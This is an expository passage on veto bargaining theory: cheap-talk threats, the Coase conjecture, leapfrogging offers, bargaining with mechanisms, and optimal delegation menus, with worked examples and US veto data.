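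So Vetoer effectively chooses between giving Proposer the go-ahead for his ideal policy, 1, and threatening a veto. Let $a$ be the compromise he proposes after a threat. A Vetoer prefers $a$ to 1 if her ideal is below $(1+a)/2$, so those Vetoers threaten and the others give the go-ahead. In equilibrium, $a$ must also be Proposer's best proposal after a threat.

If he raised the compromise slightly, he would gain at the rate $2(1-a)$ from each Vetoer who still accepted. Their ideals lie between $a/2$ and $(1+a)/2$, a range of length 1/2. He would lose $a(2-a)$ on each Vetoer who now refused, and the cut-off $a/2$ rises half as fast as $a$. The two effects balance when

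$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2(1-a) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\times a(2-a), \qquad\text{or}\qquad a^2 - 4a + 2 = 0.$$

The solution is $a = 2 - \sqrt{2}$, about 0.586. Vetoers with ideals above 0.793 give the go-ahead, and Proposer's payoff rises from $-0.704$ to about $-0.689$.

| Vetoer's ideal | Share of Vetoers | Policy without talk | Policy with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.293 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.293 to 0.333 | 2% | 0 | 0.586 |
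| 0.333 to 0.793 | 23% | 0.667 | 0.586 |
| Above 0.793 | 10% | 0.667 | 1 |

Talk lets Proposer get his ideal policy from the Vetoers who like it best. Once they have identified themselves, the rest are harder to satisfy on average, so he lowers his proposal and avoids a few vetoes. These two changes gain him about 0.012 and 0.017, respectively, but he loses about 0.014 on the large middle group, who would have accepted 0.667. Listening cannot make him worse off overall because, as Cameron and McCarty note, he could always ignore the speech.

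Vetoer's average payoff also rises, from $-0.185$ to $-0.178$, but not every Vetoer gains. Those with ideals between about 0.626 and 0.833, about a tenth of the total, would rather have 2/3 than either policy now available.

Many threats are bluffs, made by Vetoers with ideals between 1/2 and 0.793 who would accept 1 if Proposer insisted. These Vetoers outnumber those who give the go-ahead. The bluff works because Proposer cannot tell bluffers from Vetoers who would really refuse. Proposer asks for everything he wants only after Vetoer has told him that she will agree, so the only proposal she ever vetoes is the compromise, which Matthews calls ironic.

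Kartik and colleagues point out that the outcome is the same as if Proposer had offered Vetoer a menu of 0.586 and 1. Proposer would choose a different menu if he could commit to one, because a lower compromise would persuade some of the bluffers to take 1 instead. Once a Vetoer has made her threat, however, lowering the compromise can no longer persuade her to take 1.

### When threats convey nothing

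There is always another equilibrium in which talk has no effect. If Proposer ignores what Vetoer says, she might as well threaten a veto every time or at random. Her messages then contain no information, so he is right to ignore them. He proposes 2/3, as he would if she could not speak.

In some cases the only equilibrium is one in which talk conveys nothing. Talk can convey something only if some Vetoers like Proposer's ideal policy enough to ask for it. If the highest possible Vetoer ideal in the running example were 0.75 instead of 1, every Vetoer would prefer to threaten, including those who would accept 1, so Proposer would learn nothing from a threat.

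The outcome also depends on Proposer's preferences. If his loss were the distance between the policy and his ideal, each concession of the same size would add the same loss. His best single proposal would then be 1, and no equilibrium would include a compromise. Whatever compromise Vetoers expected, so many of them would threaten a veto to get it that Proposer would do better to propose something higher.

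Adding a second legislator does not make talk more precise. In *Rhetoric in legislative bargaining with asymmetric information* (Chen and Eraslan, 2014), two legislators speak to a committee chair who needs only one of their votes. The chair can also offer them private benefits, such as spending in their districts, but does not know how much they care about policy relative to those benefits. In the equilibria Chen and Eraslan study, at most one legislator can say anything informative, and he can convey only whether he will compromise or fight. Competition for the chair's favours can discourage him from saying that he will fight. The chair may therefore learn less, and end up worse off, than she would with a single legislator who has a veto, although a second legislator would strengthen her position if she had full information.

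### Threats and vetoes in the United States

Presidents use veto threats freely. Barack Obama threatened to veto five Republican initiatives in his 2015 State of the Union address and another 17 bills during the first ten weeks of the session, according to *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* (2021). The 1978 model, in which vetoes never occur, cannot explain this behaviour, because Congress would learn nothing from a threat. When the president's ideal policy is private, vetoes happen because Congress takes a risk with its proposal, and threats can work because they change what Congress believes about the president.

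Threats could also work without any private information if breaking them hurt the president politically. In a model by Ingberman and Yao (1991) that makes this assumption, the president publicly promises to veto certain bills and never signs one of them. Ronald Reagan's invitation to "tax increasers" in Congress to "make my day" looks like a promise of this kind.

*Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) compares the two explanations using 443 bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. It leaves out minor bills and bills that Congress dropped after a threat. The sample includes all 162 vetoed bills that met its criteria but only a random selection of signed bills, so the raw counts overstate how often presidents veto bills.

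| What happened before the president's decision | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, no concession by Congress | 0 | 33 |
| Threat, some concessions | 27 | 36 |
| Threat, Congress gave in completely | 10 | 0 |
| No threat | 244 | 93 |

Congress made concessions on 73 of the 106 bills that presidents threatened. The 27 bills that presidents signed after getting only part of what they wanted are a serious problem for Ingberman and Yao's model. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Cameron and colleagues estimate that such bills made up 53 per cent of all threatened bills. Both these signings and the 36 vetoes that followed partial concessions are expected in Matthews's model, because a threat leads to a compromise that some presidents accept and others don't.

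The 33 threats that brought no concession fit neither model. In 18 of these cases, Congress overrode the veto or came within ten votes of doing so. It may have written these bills to win over the legislators it needed for an override, with concessions to the president too small to appear in the records. Another five were election-year vetoes that Congress had little hope of overriding, and it may have wanted them so that voters would blame the president. The other ten cases have no obvious explanation.

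The 93 vetoes that came without a threat are harder to interpret. In Matthews's informative equilibrium, every veto follows a threat. Vetoes can occur without threats in the uninformative equilibrium, but that equilibrium always exists, so it could be used to explain away almost any evidence. To make the theory testable, Cameron and colleagues had to assume that the two sides reach the informative equilibrium whenever there is one, and that presidents do not make threats they know Congress will ignore. The model fits landmark bills best. Presidents had issued a threat before 18 of the 26 vetoes of these bills, but before only 36 of the 110 vetoes of ordinary ones.

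## 1972 to 2023: when Proposer cannot promise that an offer is final

In July 2016 President Obama vetoed a bill and told Congress he would sign a version that addressed his concerns. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, quote his message to show why a theory of final offers is incomplete. Proposer can usually make another offer, and if Vetoer expects a better one, she may refuse a first offer she would have accepted as final.

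### A seller who keeps cutting his price

In the bicycle sale, the buyer's value is \$100 or \$20 with equal probability, and a final price of \$100 earns the seller \$50 on average. Suppose the seller can name a new price after every refusal, for as long as he likes, and each round of delay reduces both sides' gains by 10 per cent. If every \$100 buyer accepted his first price, he would infer from a refusal that the buyer's value was \$20, and he would ask for \$20 next. But then a \$100 buyer could gain \$80 by waiting one round, which is worth \$72 to her now, so she would refuse any first price above \$28.

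Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, solve this problem for any two values $v_L$ and $v_H$. If $\delta$ is the value today of a dollar in the next round, and $n$ price cuts are still to come, the seller asks for

$$v_L + (1-\delta^n)(v_H - v_L).$$

Here he asks for \$35.20, then \$28, then \$20. A \$100 buyer is indifferent between the three, since each is worth \$64.80 to her after discounting to the first round, and three quarters of these buyers accept immediately. If more of them did, the seller would cut his price to \$20 straight after a refusal, and they would have done better to wait. He earns \$24.45 on average, less than half of what a final offer would bring. If a round of delay reduces payoffs by only 1 per cent, he starts at about \$22.38 and earns about \$20.48.

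The economist Ronald Coase predicted this collapse in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). According to the *Coase conjecture*, a monopolist who sells a durable good and can change his price quickly loses nearly all his power over the price, because buyers wait for the cuts they know are coming. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) quotes Coase as saying this happens "in the twinkling of an eye".

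The seller earns less when he cannot commit to a final price, but total gains are higher. He keeps cutting his price until even the \$20 buyer gets the bicycle. If each round of delay reduces the gains by 10 per cent, seller and buyer together gain \$56.85 on average, compared with \$50 at a final price of \$100. The total approaches the maximum of \$60 as the loss from each round of delay approaches zero.

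In the 1980s, economists proved the conjecture for cases where even the lowest-value buyer values the good at clearly more than it costs the seller. Ali and colleagues recount two exceptions. If buyers' values extend down to the seller's cost, there are also equilibria in which he keeps his monopoly profit. In these equilibria, buyers would take any unexpected price cut as a sign that many more will follow, so the seller holds his price. The other exception arises when buyers can shop elsewhere. Those with low values leave at once, so a refusal no longer gives the seller a reason to lower his price.

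### Hiding information from oneself

In *Sequentially Optimal Mechanisms*, Skreta (2006) proved that a seller who cannot commit to what he will offer in later rounds does best to post a price in every round. Her model has a fixed number of rounds, and in each one the seller can choose any mechanism, including ones more elaborate than a price.

In Skreta's model, the seller sees every message the buyer sends. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta let him choose how much to see, so he can arrange to learn less if he cannot promise to ignore what he learns. In their version of the revelation principle, the buyer privately reports her type to a device, which gives the seller only a belief about her type and determines the sale based on that belief. The device must satisfy the usual incentive and participation constraints, and the beliefs it gives the seller must be accurate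 on average, so that he has reason to hold them. The seller must also want to carry out the action planned for him in the next round, given his belief.

With this freedom, the seller can sometimes beat posted prices by *rationing*, which means turning away some buyers who are willing to pay. Suppose there are two rounds, the buyer's value is uniform on $[0,1]$, and both sides value a dollar in the second round at 95 cents. With posted prices, the seller's best plan is to charge about 0.48 and then 0.46, which earns him 0.2397. He can instead offer the good for 0.44 in the first round and let a machine turn away 62 per cent of those who ask for it, without telling him whether the buyer asked. A buyer who didn't get the good in the first round may still value it highly, so the seller is willing to charge 0.50 in the second. This plan earns him 0.2409, compared with 0.25 under full commitment.

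Rationing does not increase the bicycle seller's earnings. Doval and Skreta prove that when the buyer has two possible values and the bargaining can go on forever, a seller who can choose any mechanism in each round earns exactly as much as one who can only post prices. If he turns away some keen buyers, his expectation of the buyer's value falls more slowly, but the same thing happens with posted prices when some keen buyers choose to wait.

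### Starting with the low offer

When Proposer cannot promise that an offer is final, bargaining over a policy gives him a remedy that a seller lacks. Ali and colleagues introduce it with an example in which Vetoer's ideal policy is either 0.4 or 0.7. The policy can be anything from 0 to 1. Vetoer's loss is the distance between the policy and her ideal, and Proposer's payoff is the policy itself. If he knew her type, he would offer 0.8 to the low type and 1 to the high type.

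Proposer gains nothing by offering a menu of 0.8 and 1, because the high type would also choose 0.8. The best single proposal that both types accept is 0.8. The best menu that separates them consists of 0.4 and 1. The high type's ideal lies halfway between these, so she is indifferent and, by the usual convention, takes 1. The low type takes 0.4, her ideal. If the high type has probability $\mu$, the menu earns Proposer $0.4(1-\mu) + \mu$, which exceeds 0.8 when $\mu$ is greater than 2/3.

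Now suppose he can offer only one policy at a time and cannot commit to later offers. He can no longer imitate the menu by offering 1, meant for the high type, and then 0.4 after a refusal. If only the low type refused 1, Proposer would want to offer her 0.8 instead of 0.4, since she would accept that too. The high type foresees this and refuses 1. Ali and colleagues show that when both sides are patient, no equilibrium with falling offers earns Proposer more than about 0.8.

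He can do better by starting with the low offer, a tactic called *leapfrogging*. If a round of delay reduces each side's gain over the status quo by 1 per cent, he first proposes 0.396. The low type accepts, since this is almost exactly what she wants. The high type refuses, because getting a policy of 1 a round later is worth just as much to her. Proposer then knows that he faces the high type and proposes 1 until she accepts. He has no reason to offer less, because no remaining type would refuse 1.

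Suppose the high type has probability 3/4. The following table shows the final policies and Proposer's payoff after allowing for delay:

| Proposer's plan | Low type gets | High type gets | Proposer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proposal of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Menu of 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.396 first, then 1 | 0.396 | 1, a round later | 0.84 |
| 1 for 41 rounds, then 0.8 | 0.8, after 41 rounds | 1 | 0.88 |

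The last plan requires commitment. The high type accepts 1 at once only because she would have to wait so long for 0.8, but once she had accepted, only the low type would remain and Proposer would want to offer 0.8 immediately. Leapfrogging therefore reproduces the menu in this example, though a Proposer who could commit to a sequence of offers would do better.

A seller cannot leapfrog because every buyer prefers a lower price, so the keenest buyers would be the first to accept even a low opening price. In policy bargaining, an offer can be too low for the Vetoer whose ideal is closest to Proposer's, so Proposer can deal with the most reluctant type first.

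Leapfrogging from the start is an equilibrium only for some probabilities of the high type. If this probability is below about 2/3, Proposer makes falling offers that end at 0.8. If it is close to 1, he is too tempted to open with an offer of 1. Some high types accept this offer, and after a refusal he chooses at random between leapfrogging and falling offers. In each case, a patient Proposer earns close to what he would from the better of the single proposal and the menu.

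### Two kinds of equilibrium

Ali and colleagues then allow a continuous range of ideals and assume that Vetoer has quadratic losses. They first find an upper limit on what Proposer could earn with full commitment. As in a sale, delay works like a lottery when both sides are equally patient, so any sequence of offers is equivalent to a mechanism without delay and cannot earn Proposer more than the best such mechanism.

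Their main theorem is that, when players are patient, there is an equilibrium in which Proposer earns almost this maximum without any commitment. It requires that Proposer's payoff be concave, which rules out a taste for risk, that no Vetoer's ideal lie above his own, and that an equilibrium exist for any beliefs he might hold. It also requires that the best mechanism be a menu of every policy from some minimum $c^*$ up to Proposer's ideal of 1. The best mechanism takes this form, for example, when Proposer has linear or quadratic losses and the logarithm of the density of Vetoer's ideals is concave, as it is for many common distributions.

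In another possible equilibrium, Proposer loses most of his power. He starts with a demanding proposal and quickly makes one concession after another, as Coase's seller does. With patient players and some ideals at or below the status quo, the result is close to full delegation, where Vetoer gets her ideal policy whenever it lies between 0 and 1. This equilibrium exists if the lowest possible ideal is at most 0 or the highest is at most 1/2. In the second case, if the lowest ideal is positive, he stops conceding at twice that ideal because every Vetoer would accept that offer.

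Whether the chance to make further proposals helps Proposer can depend on which of the two equilibria is played. Suppose his payoff is the policy, and Vetoer's ideal lies between 0 and 1 with density $\frac{1}{2} + v$, so that higher ideals are more likely. His best mechanism is then no compromise, a single final proposal of 1, which passes 62.5 per cent of the time and earns him 0.625 on average. If he can keep making proposals and Vetoer expects him to give in, he earns only her average ideal, about 0.583.

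He can get back to almost 0.625 by first proposing the status quo. Every Vetoer with an ideal below 1/2 accepts, since she expects him to propose 1 from then on, which she likes less. Those who refuse have ideals above 1/2 and will all accept 1. The first proposal therefore ends the bargaining with exactly those Vetoers who would otherwise have tempted him to compromise. He keeps to this plan because if he opened with anything else, both sides would switch to the equilibrium with falling offers, which is worse for him.

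Ali and colleagues construct a similar equilibrium whenever full delegation is not the best mechanism and ideals meet the same condition as for the equilibrium with falling offers. Proposer first offers 0, then a falling sequence of policies that stops at $c^*$. Ali and colleagues also prove that Proposer cannot come close to the maximum without leapfrogging if the best mechanism is essentially unique and is not full delegation. Which equilibrium prevails depends on each side's expectations of the other, which they interpret as political norms.

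In the running example, the norm does not matter. Vetoer's ideal is uniform on $[-1,1]$, and Kartik and colleagues showed that full delegation is the best mechanism for Proposer when the density of ideals does not rise between 0 and 1. Even the equilibrium with falling offers therefore gives him the maximum, and there can be no worse one when some ideals are negative and both sides are patient. His payoff is

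$$-\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 (1-v)^2\,dv = -\frac{2}{3},$$

compared with about $-0.704$ from his best single proposal. Vetoer gains as well, since her payoff rises from $-0.185$ to $-0.167$. A Proposer who cannot make a final offer is better off here than one who can make nothing else.

### When either side may propose a mechanism

In the models so far, only the uninformed side makes proposals, and it can propose another mechanism whenever one fails to produce a deal. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski 2022) changes both assumptions. In each round, a randomly chosen side may propose any mechanism, such as a menu, a different bargaining procedure or a list of menus. If the other side accepts, both are bound by the outcome, even if the good ends up with the person who values it less.

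Suppose two heirs, Alice and Bob, must agree on who gets a bicycle. It is worth \$20 to him, as both know, and its value to her is uniform between \$0 and \$100. Each is equally likely to make the next proposal. Pęski proves that Bob's equilibrium payoff is unique, and that one of the two immediately proposes a menu with at most three options. With patient players, Alice chooses between:

- giving up the bicycle for \$10;
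- a coin toss for the bicycle, with no payment;
- taking the bicycle and paying Bob \$30.

In effect, Alice and Bob each start with a half share in the bicycle. Alice can keep her share, sell it at a rate of \$20 for the whole bicycle, or buy Bob's share at a rate of \$60 for the whole bicycle. Bob values the bicycle at \$20, and \$60 is the price he would choose if he owned it and could make a final offer. Alice sells if she values the bicycle at less than \$20 and buys if she values it at more than \$60. If one side is more likely to make proposals, it starts with a larger share.

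This menu is the best one for Bob among those that leave every type of Alice at least as well off as she would be if he knew her value. He gets \$18 on average, compared with \$26 if he knew her value. Together they get \$48 instead of the possible \$52, because an Alice who values the bicycle at between \$20 and \$60 sometimes loses the coin toss to Bob.

Alice can protect herself from what Bob might infer from her proposal by offering a list of menus and letting him pick one. If she proposed a single menu, he might infer something about her value that made him refuse it. With the list, whatever he believes about her, there is a menu that he finds acceptable and that still gives her enough. When the two sides can propose only simple deals, there are usually many equilibria, because such inferences can deter Alice from making proposals that would otherwise benefit her.

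If the uninformed side makes all the proposals, Pęski's result contradicts the Coase conjecture. The bicycle seller proposes a binding choice between buying for \$100 and walking away for good, and earns the full \$50. A \$20 buyer agrees to this procedure because she expects nothing better, and then walks away. Since the seller expects both types to agree, he would not take a refusal as a sign that the buyer's value is low, so he has no reason to make a better offer. In Doval and Skreta's model, by contrast, the two sides cannot agree to stop bargaining before the bicycle is sold.

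Seller and buyer would both gain by reopening such an agreement after she has walked away. Pęski finds that letting them restart the bargaining by mutual consent cannot reduce the uninformed side's payoff. He adds that Coase's logic might apply again if renegotiation worked differently.

Real negotiators do propose menus. Pęski observed talks between 2016 and 2018 over staff and faculty pensions at three Ontario universities. The universities cared only about the total cost and did not know which benefits employees valued most. The universities eventually proposed several options, and the employees' side chose one.

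This kind of result can also hold without payments between the two sides. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms* (Pęski 2019) studies two people dividing a pie that is part chocolate and part strawberry, when only one person's tastes are known. If they take turns making proposals and rounds are short, the outcome is again the menu that is best for the uninformed side among those that give each type of the informed side at least what she would get if her tastes were known. With more than two flavours, there can be an equilibrium in which some types get less than that.

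## 2021: the best menu when Vetoer knows her own ideal policy

A Proposer who can commit can offer a menu of any policies he chooses and let Vetoer pick one, instead of making offers one after another. Kartik and colleagues asked which menu is best for him and whether any other way of bargaining could beat it.

The 2021 model generalises the running example. Vetoer's ideal $v$ can have any distribution $F$ whose density $f$ is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and $v$ may also fall outside that range. Vetoer still has quadratic losses, but Proposer's payoff $u(a)$ can be any concave function that peaks at 1, so he is either risk-averse or risk-neutral. The two leading cases are quadratic losses and linear losses. With linear losses, his loss equals the distance between the policy and 1.

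### Why one proposal is rarely enough

For any single proposal $a$ between 0 and 1, Proposer does better to offer every policy from $a$ to 1. Vetoers with ideals below $a$ make the same choice as before, because none of the new options is closer to their ideal than $a$. Vetoers with ideals above $a$ now choose a policy higher than $a$, which Proposer also prefers.

In the running example, the best single proposal is 2/3 and gives Proposer about $-0.704$. His payoff rises to $-0.691$ if he adds every policy between 2/3 and 1, or to $-0.694$ if he adds only his own ideal. He can add his ideal to any menu without risk, since a Vetoer who switches to it would otherwise have chosen something he likes less. He gains nothing from offering policies below 0 or above 1.

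The difficult choice is which of the policies in between to offer. Adding one to the menu wins over some Vetoers who would have kept the status quo, but also attracts some who would have chosen a policy closer to 1.

A seller deciding whether to add a cheap lottery ticket to his best price faces a similar choice, and the one-price proof shows that he should never add it. But that proof relies on his control over payments. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who earns a larger commission on better products and decides which ones to show a customer, but cannot change their prices. A product of quality $a$ costs $a^2/2$, and a customer of type $v$ values it at $va$, so she gains $va - a^2/2$. A Vetoer with ideal $v$ ranks policies in exactly the same way, so Proposer's problem is like the salesperson's rather than the seller's.

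The one-price proof also treats a menu as a random choice among single prices. That step fails here because a menu can sort Vetoers in a way that no random choice among single proposals can. From a menu of 1/2 and 1, a Vetoer with an ideal of 0.9 takes 1 and a Vetoer with an ideal of 0.6 takes 1/2. If Proposer instead drew a single proposal at random, he would have to propose 1 every time to ensure that the first Vetoer got 1, and the second Vetoer would then accept 1 as well.

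### Removing an interval from the menu

Suppose Proposer starts with full delegation, offering every policy from 0 to 1, and then removes those between $l$ and $h$. Vetoers with ideals in the gap must now choose $l$ or $h$. Those in the lower half choose $l$, which hurts Proposer, and those in the upper half choose $h$, which helps him.

If the density does not rise across the gap, at least as many Vetoers move down as move up. The average policy then stays the same or falls, and the outcomes become more spread out, so a Proposer with no taste for risk cannot gain from the gap. He can construct any menu that includes his ideal by cutting gaps into the full range, so full delegation is the best menu whenever the density does not rise between 0 and 1. Kartik and colleagues prove that lotteries cannot improve on it.

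We can calculate the cost of a gap in the running example. Vetoer's ideal falls in a gap of width $w$ with probability $w/2$. Before the removal, the policies these Vetoers choose are spread evenly over the gap, with a variance of $w^2/12$. Afterwards they are split equally between its two ends, with a variance of $w^2/4$. The average policy does not change, so the removal costs Proposer

$$\frac{w}{2}\left(\frac{w^2}{4} - \frac{w^2}{12}\right) = \frac{w^3}{12}.$$

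Removing everything between 0 and 1 leaves only his own ideal and costs him 1/12, which lowers his payoff from $-2/3$ to $-0.75$. If he keeps 1/2 as well, there are two gaps of width 1/2, which together cost only 1/48, and he gets $-0.6875$. This is his best menu of two policies if one of them must be 1. He can do slightly better with 0.4 and 0.8, which give him $-0.68$. (Adding 1 to this pair would help him further, but that would make three policies.)

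| Menu | Proposer's payoff | Vetoer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only (no compromise) | −0.750 | −0.208 | −0.958 |
| 2/3 only (best single proposal) | −0.704 | −0.185 | −0.889 |
| 2/3 to 1 | −0.691 | −0.179 | −0.870 |
| 1/2 and 1 | −0.688 | −0.177 | −0.865 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | −0.680 | −0.173 | −0.853 |
| 0 to 1 (full delegation) | −0.667 | −0.167 | −0.833 |

A short menu gets most of the benefit of full delegation. The best menu of $n$ policies falls short of full delegation by $1/(3(2n+1)^2)$, which is 0.037 for a single proposal, 0.013 for two policies and 0.007 for three.

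Under full delegation, every Vetoer with an ideal between 0 and 1 gets her ideal policy, even though Proposer could have committed to any other menu. The status quo remains only when Vetoer's ideal is negative, and then no other policy would suit both sides better. Kartik and colleagues stress how unusual this is. A seller usually limits the rents left to keen buyers by excluding other buyers, so private information prevents some mutually beneficial trades. Here Vetoer's information rent is large, but the two sides never miss a change they would both prefer.

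In the running example, Proposer's best menu also gives the largest total payoff of any menu of policies between 0 and 1, because Vetoer always prefers to have more of these policies to choose from.

Full delegation requires that some Vetoers have ideals at or below the status quo. If the lowest possible ideal were 0.3, every Vetoer would accept 0.6, so Proposer would have no reason to offer anything lower.

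### When Proposer should insist on his ideal

The argument about gaps reverses if the density of Vetoer's ideal policy is increasing and Proposer has linear losses. More Vetoers then move up than down when he removes an interval from the menu, so the average policy rises. Because his losses are linear, he does not mind the extra spread. He should therefore offer only his own ideal policy.

One application is a criminal trial. The prosecutor is Proposer and wants the most severe penalty he can get. The jury is Vetoer. It has its own view $v$ of how serious the crime was, can always acquit, and picks the available verdict closest to its view. Under the American doctrine of *lesser-included offenses*, a jury may convict a defendant of a less serious offence contained in the one charged, such as manslaughter when the charge is murder. If the prosecutor brings the maximum charge, the doctrine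 amounts to full delegation.

Suppose $v$ lies between 0 and 1 and the prosecutor's payoff is the penalty itself. The table shows the average penalty for three densities:

| Density of the jury's view | Maximum charge only | Best single charge | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac{1}{2}+v$ (severe views more common) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| $\frac{3}{2}-v$ (lenient views more common) | 0.375 | 0.385 | 0.417 |

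When juries tend to be severe, the prosecutor does best by making them choose between the maximum penalty and acquittal, and the doctrine leaves him 0.042 worse off. When juries tend to be lenient, he would offer the full range of verdicts anyway, so the doctrine makes no difference. If he could bring only one charge, the doctrine would help him by raising the average penalty from 0.385 to 0.417.

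In the first row, a single proposal is best for the prosecutor but not for the two sides together. With quadratic losses, the jury loses an average of 0.083 under no compromise, twice what the prosecutor gains, and nothing under full delegation. In the second row, the prosecutor is indifferent between the two menus, but the jury is not.

A rising density is sufficient, but not necessary, for the best menu to contain no compromise. If Proposer adds a compromise $a$ to a menu containing his ideal of 1, it attracts Vetoers with ideals between $a/2$ and $(1+a)/2$. He gains $a$ from each of those below 1/2, who would have refused 1, and loses $1-a$ on each of those above 1/2, who would have accepted 1. The lower range has width $(1-a)/2$ and the upper range has width $a/2$. Multiplying the gain and the loss by these widths gives $a(1-a)/2$ in both cases, so the compromise benefits Proposer only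 if the density is higher on average in the lower range.

Lotteries let Proposer target other ranges around 1/2, so the exact condition is stricter. With linear losses, no compromise is the best mechanism if and only if the average density between 1/2 and t is at least as high as the average density between s and 1/2 whenever 0 ≤ s < 1/2 < t ≤ 1.

Some compromise is always better than none if Proposer's payoff is smooth at his ideal. As in the running example, a small enough concession then lowers his payoff much less than avoiding vetoes raises it. With linear losses, the loss is proportional to the concession, so it can outweigh the gain.

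### Risk aversion and menus with a minimum

Kartik and colleagues measure Proposer's dislike of risk by $\kappa$, the smallest value of $-u''(a)$ between 0 and 1. It is 0 for linear losses and 2 for quadratic losses. They prove that full delegation is the best mechanism if

$$\kappa F(v) - u'(v)f(v) \quad\text{does not fall as } v \text{ rises from 0 to 1.}$$

This condition allows the density to rise, and to rise faster the more risk-averse Proposer is. For any given density, full delegation is best if he is sufficiently risk-averse. With quadratic losses, the condition becomes $(1-v)f'(v) \le 2f(v)$, which the density $\frac{1}{2}+v$ satisfies. Facing juries with this density, a prosecutor with linear losses would offer a single charge, but one with quadratic losses would choose full delegation. This would give him an expected payoff of $-0.25$, compared with about $-0.304$ from his best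 single charge and $-0.375$ from the maximum charge alone.

Between these extremes, Proposer may do best with an *interval menu*, which contains every policy from some minimum $c$ up to 1. Full delegation is the interval menu with $c = 0$, and no compromise is the one with $c = 1$. An interval menu is best if the density of Vetoer's ideal policy has a concave logarithm and Proposer's loss is linear, quadratic or any mixture of the two, with weight $\gamma$ on the squared distance from his ideal and $1-\gamma$ on the distance itself. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all meet the density condition.

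To find the best minimum, consider what happens if Proposer lowers $c$ slightly. He wins over some Vetoers with ideals near $c/2$, who would otherwise have kept the status quo. But he gets a slightly lower policy from Vetoers with ideals between $c/2$ and $c$, who all choose the minimum. At the best $c$ these effects balance:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f(c/2)\,\big[u(c) - u(0)\big] \;=\; u'(c)\,\big[F(c) - F(c/2)\big].$$

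For the density $\frac{1}{2}+v$, the solution is $c = (1-\gamma)/(4\gamma)$. This falls as $\gamma$ rises, so a more risk-averse Proposer concedes more to avoid a veto. If $\gamma$ is at most 1/5, $c$ is at least 1 and Proposer offers only his ideal. He offers everything from 1/2 to 1 at $\gamma = 1/3$, everything from 1/4 to 1 at $\gamma = 1/2$, and the full range at $\gamma = 1$.

For more general densities, the conditions for an interval menu combine those for full delegation and no compromise. Above the menu's minimum, $c$, the condition for full delegation must hold, so that Proposer gains nothing by removing an interval. Below $c$, the conditions resemble those for no compromise, with $c$ in place of 1, so that he gains nothing by adding a lower option. With linear losses, a single-peaked density always leads to an interval menu. If Vetoer's most common ideal is positive, the minimum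 is at most twice that ideal. Proposer would offer $2v$ to a Vetoer with a known ideal $v$ of 1/2 or less, so under uncertainty he concedes at least as much as he would if he knew that her ideal was the most common one.

Interval menus can be suboptimal when Vetoers are polarised. Suppose Proposer has linear losses and the density of Vetoer's ideal policy $v$ is $\frac{1}{2} + 2\left|v - \frac{1}{2}\right|$ between 0 and 1, so that moderate ideals are the least common. Full delegation and no compromise both yield an average policy of 0.5. The best menu without lotteries offers every policy from 0 to about 0.227, plus the policy 1. It yields an average of about 0.525 because it gives the most reluctant Vetoers their ideal policies while making moderates choose between about 0.227 and 1.

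A single proposal below 1 can be the best menu only if almost no Vetoer has a higher ideal, since otherwise Proposer would gain by adding the policies above it. Saran (2020) studied take-it-or-leave-it offers under different assumptions about the range of ideals. For example, suppose Proposer has linear losses and Vetoer's ideal $v$ lies between 0 and 1/2 with density $8v$. Proposer's best menu is a single proposal of about 0.577, which yields an average policy about 15 per cent higher than full delegation. He could add every policy from there up to 1, but no Vetoer would choose the additions. Saran also gives examples in which neither a take-it-or-leave-it offer nor a minimum acceptable policy is best.

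### When lotteries help

Proposer may want agreement from Vetoers whose ideal policies are just below 1/2, who narrowly refuse his ideal, without tempting those well above 1/2 to accept less. A lottery can do this. Kartik and colleagues consider linear losses and a density of Vetoer's ideal policy that rises everywhere except in a small range around 1/2, such as 0.45 to 0.55, where it falls.

If Proposer added a certain policy of 1/2 to his ideal of 1, every Vetoer with an ideal between 1/4 and 3/4 would choose it, and he would lose more from the upper half of this group than he gained from the lower half. He can instead add a gamble that yields a policy of 0.1 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. The average policy is still 1/2, but because of the risk, only Vetoers with ideals between 0.45 and 0.55 choose the gamble. Those with ideals below 1/2 move from 0 to this average, and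 those with ideals above 1/2 move from 1 to it. The density falls over this range, so more Vetoers move up than down, and the average policy rises.

The gamble works only if Vetoer must accept its result. A Vetoer with an ideal of 0.47 would refuse a policy of 1 if she could still veto it after the draw. Whether she can depends on the setting. For instance, a senate that has confirmed a judge with unknown views cannot reverse the confirmation when the judge's opinions turn out to be extreme.

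To rule out lotteries in other cases, Kartik and colleagues start with the envelope formula. If $\alpha(v)$ is the policy that type $v$ chooses from a menu, then

$$v\,\alpha(v) - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(v)^2 \;=\; \int_0^v \alpha(s)\,ds.$$

In a sale, the same formula determines the payment once the seller has chosen who gets the good. Here there is no payment to adjust, so the formula restricts the policies themselves. This makes the problem difficult, because averaging two policy rules that satisfy the formula generally produces a rule that doesn't.

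The proof therefore relaxes the problem by allowing the left-hand side to exceed the right, with a penalty to Proposer of $\kappa$ times the excess. Replacing a lottery of variance $\sigma^2$ with its average policy creates an excess of $\sigma^2/2$, so the penalty is $\kappa\sigma^2/2$. But it also removes the risk Proposer faced, a benefit to him of at least $\kappa\sigma^2/2$. Replacing every lottery in any mechanism this way therefore leaves him at least as well off in the relaxed problem as he was with lotteries. If an ordinary menu solves the relaxed problem, no mechanism with lotteries can beat it.

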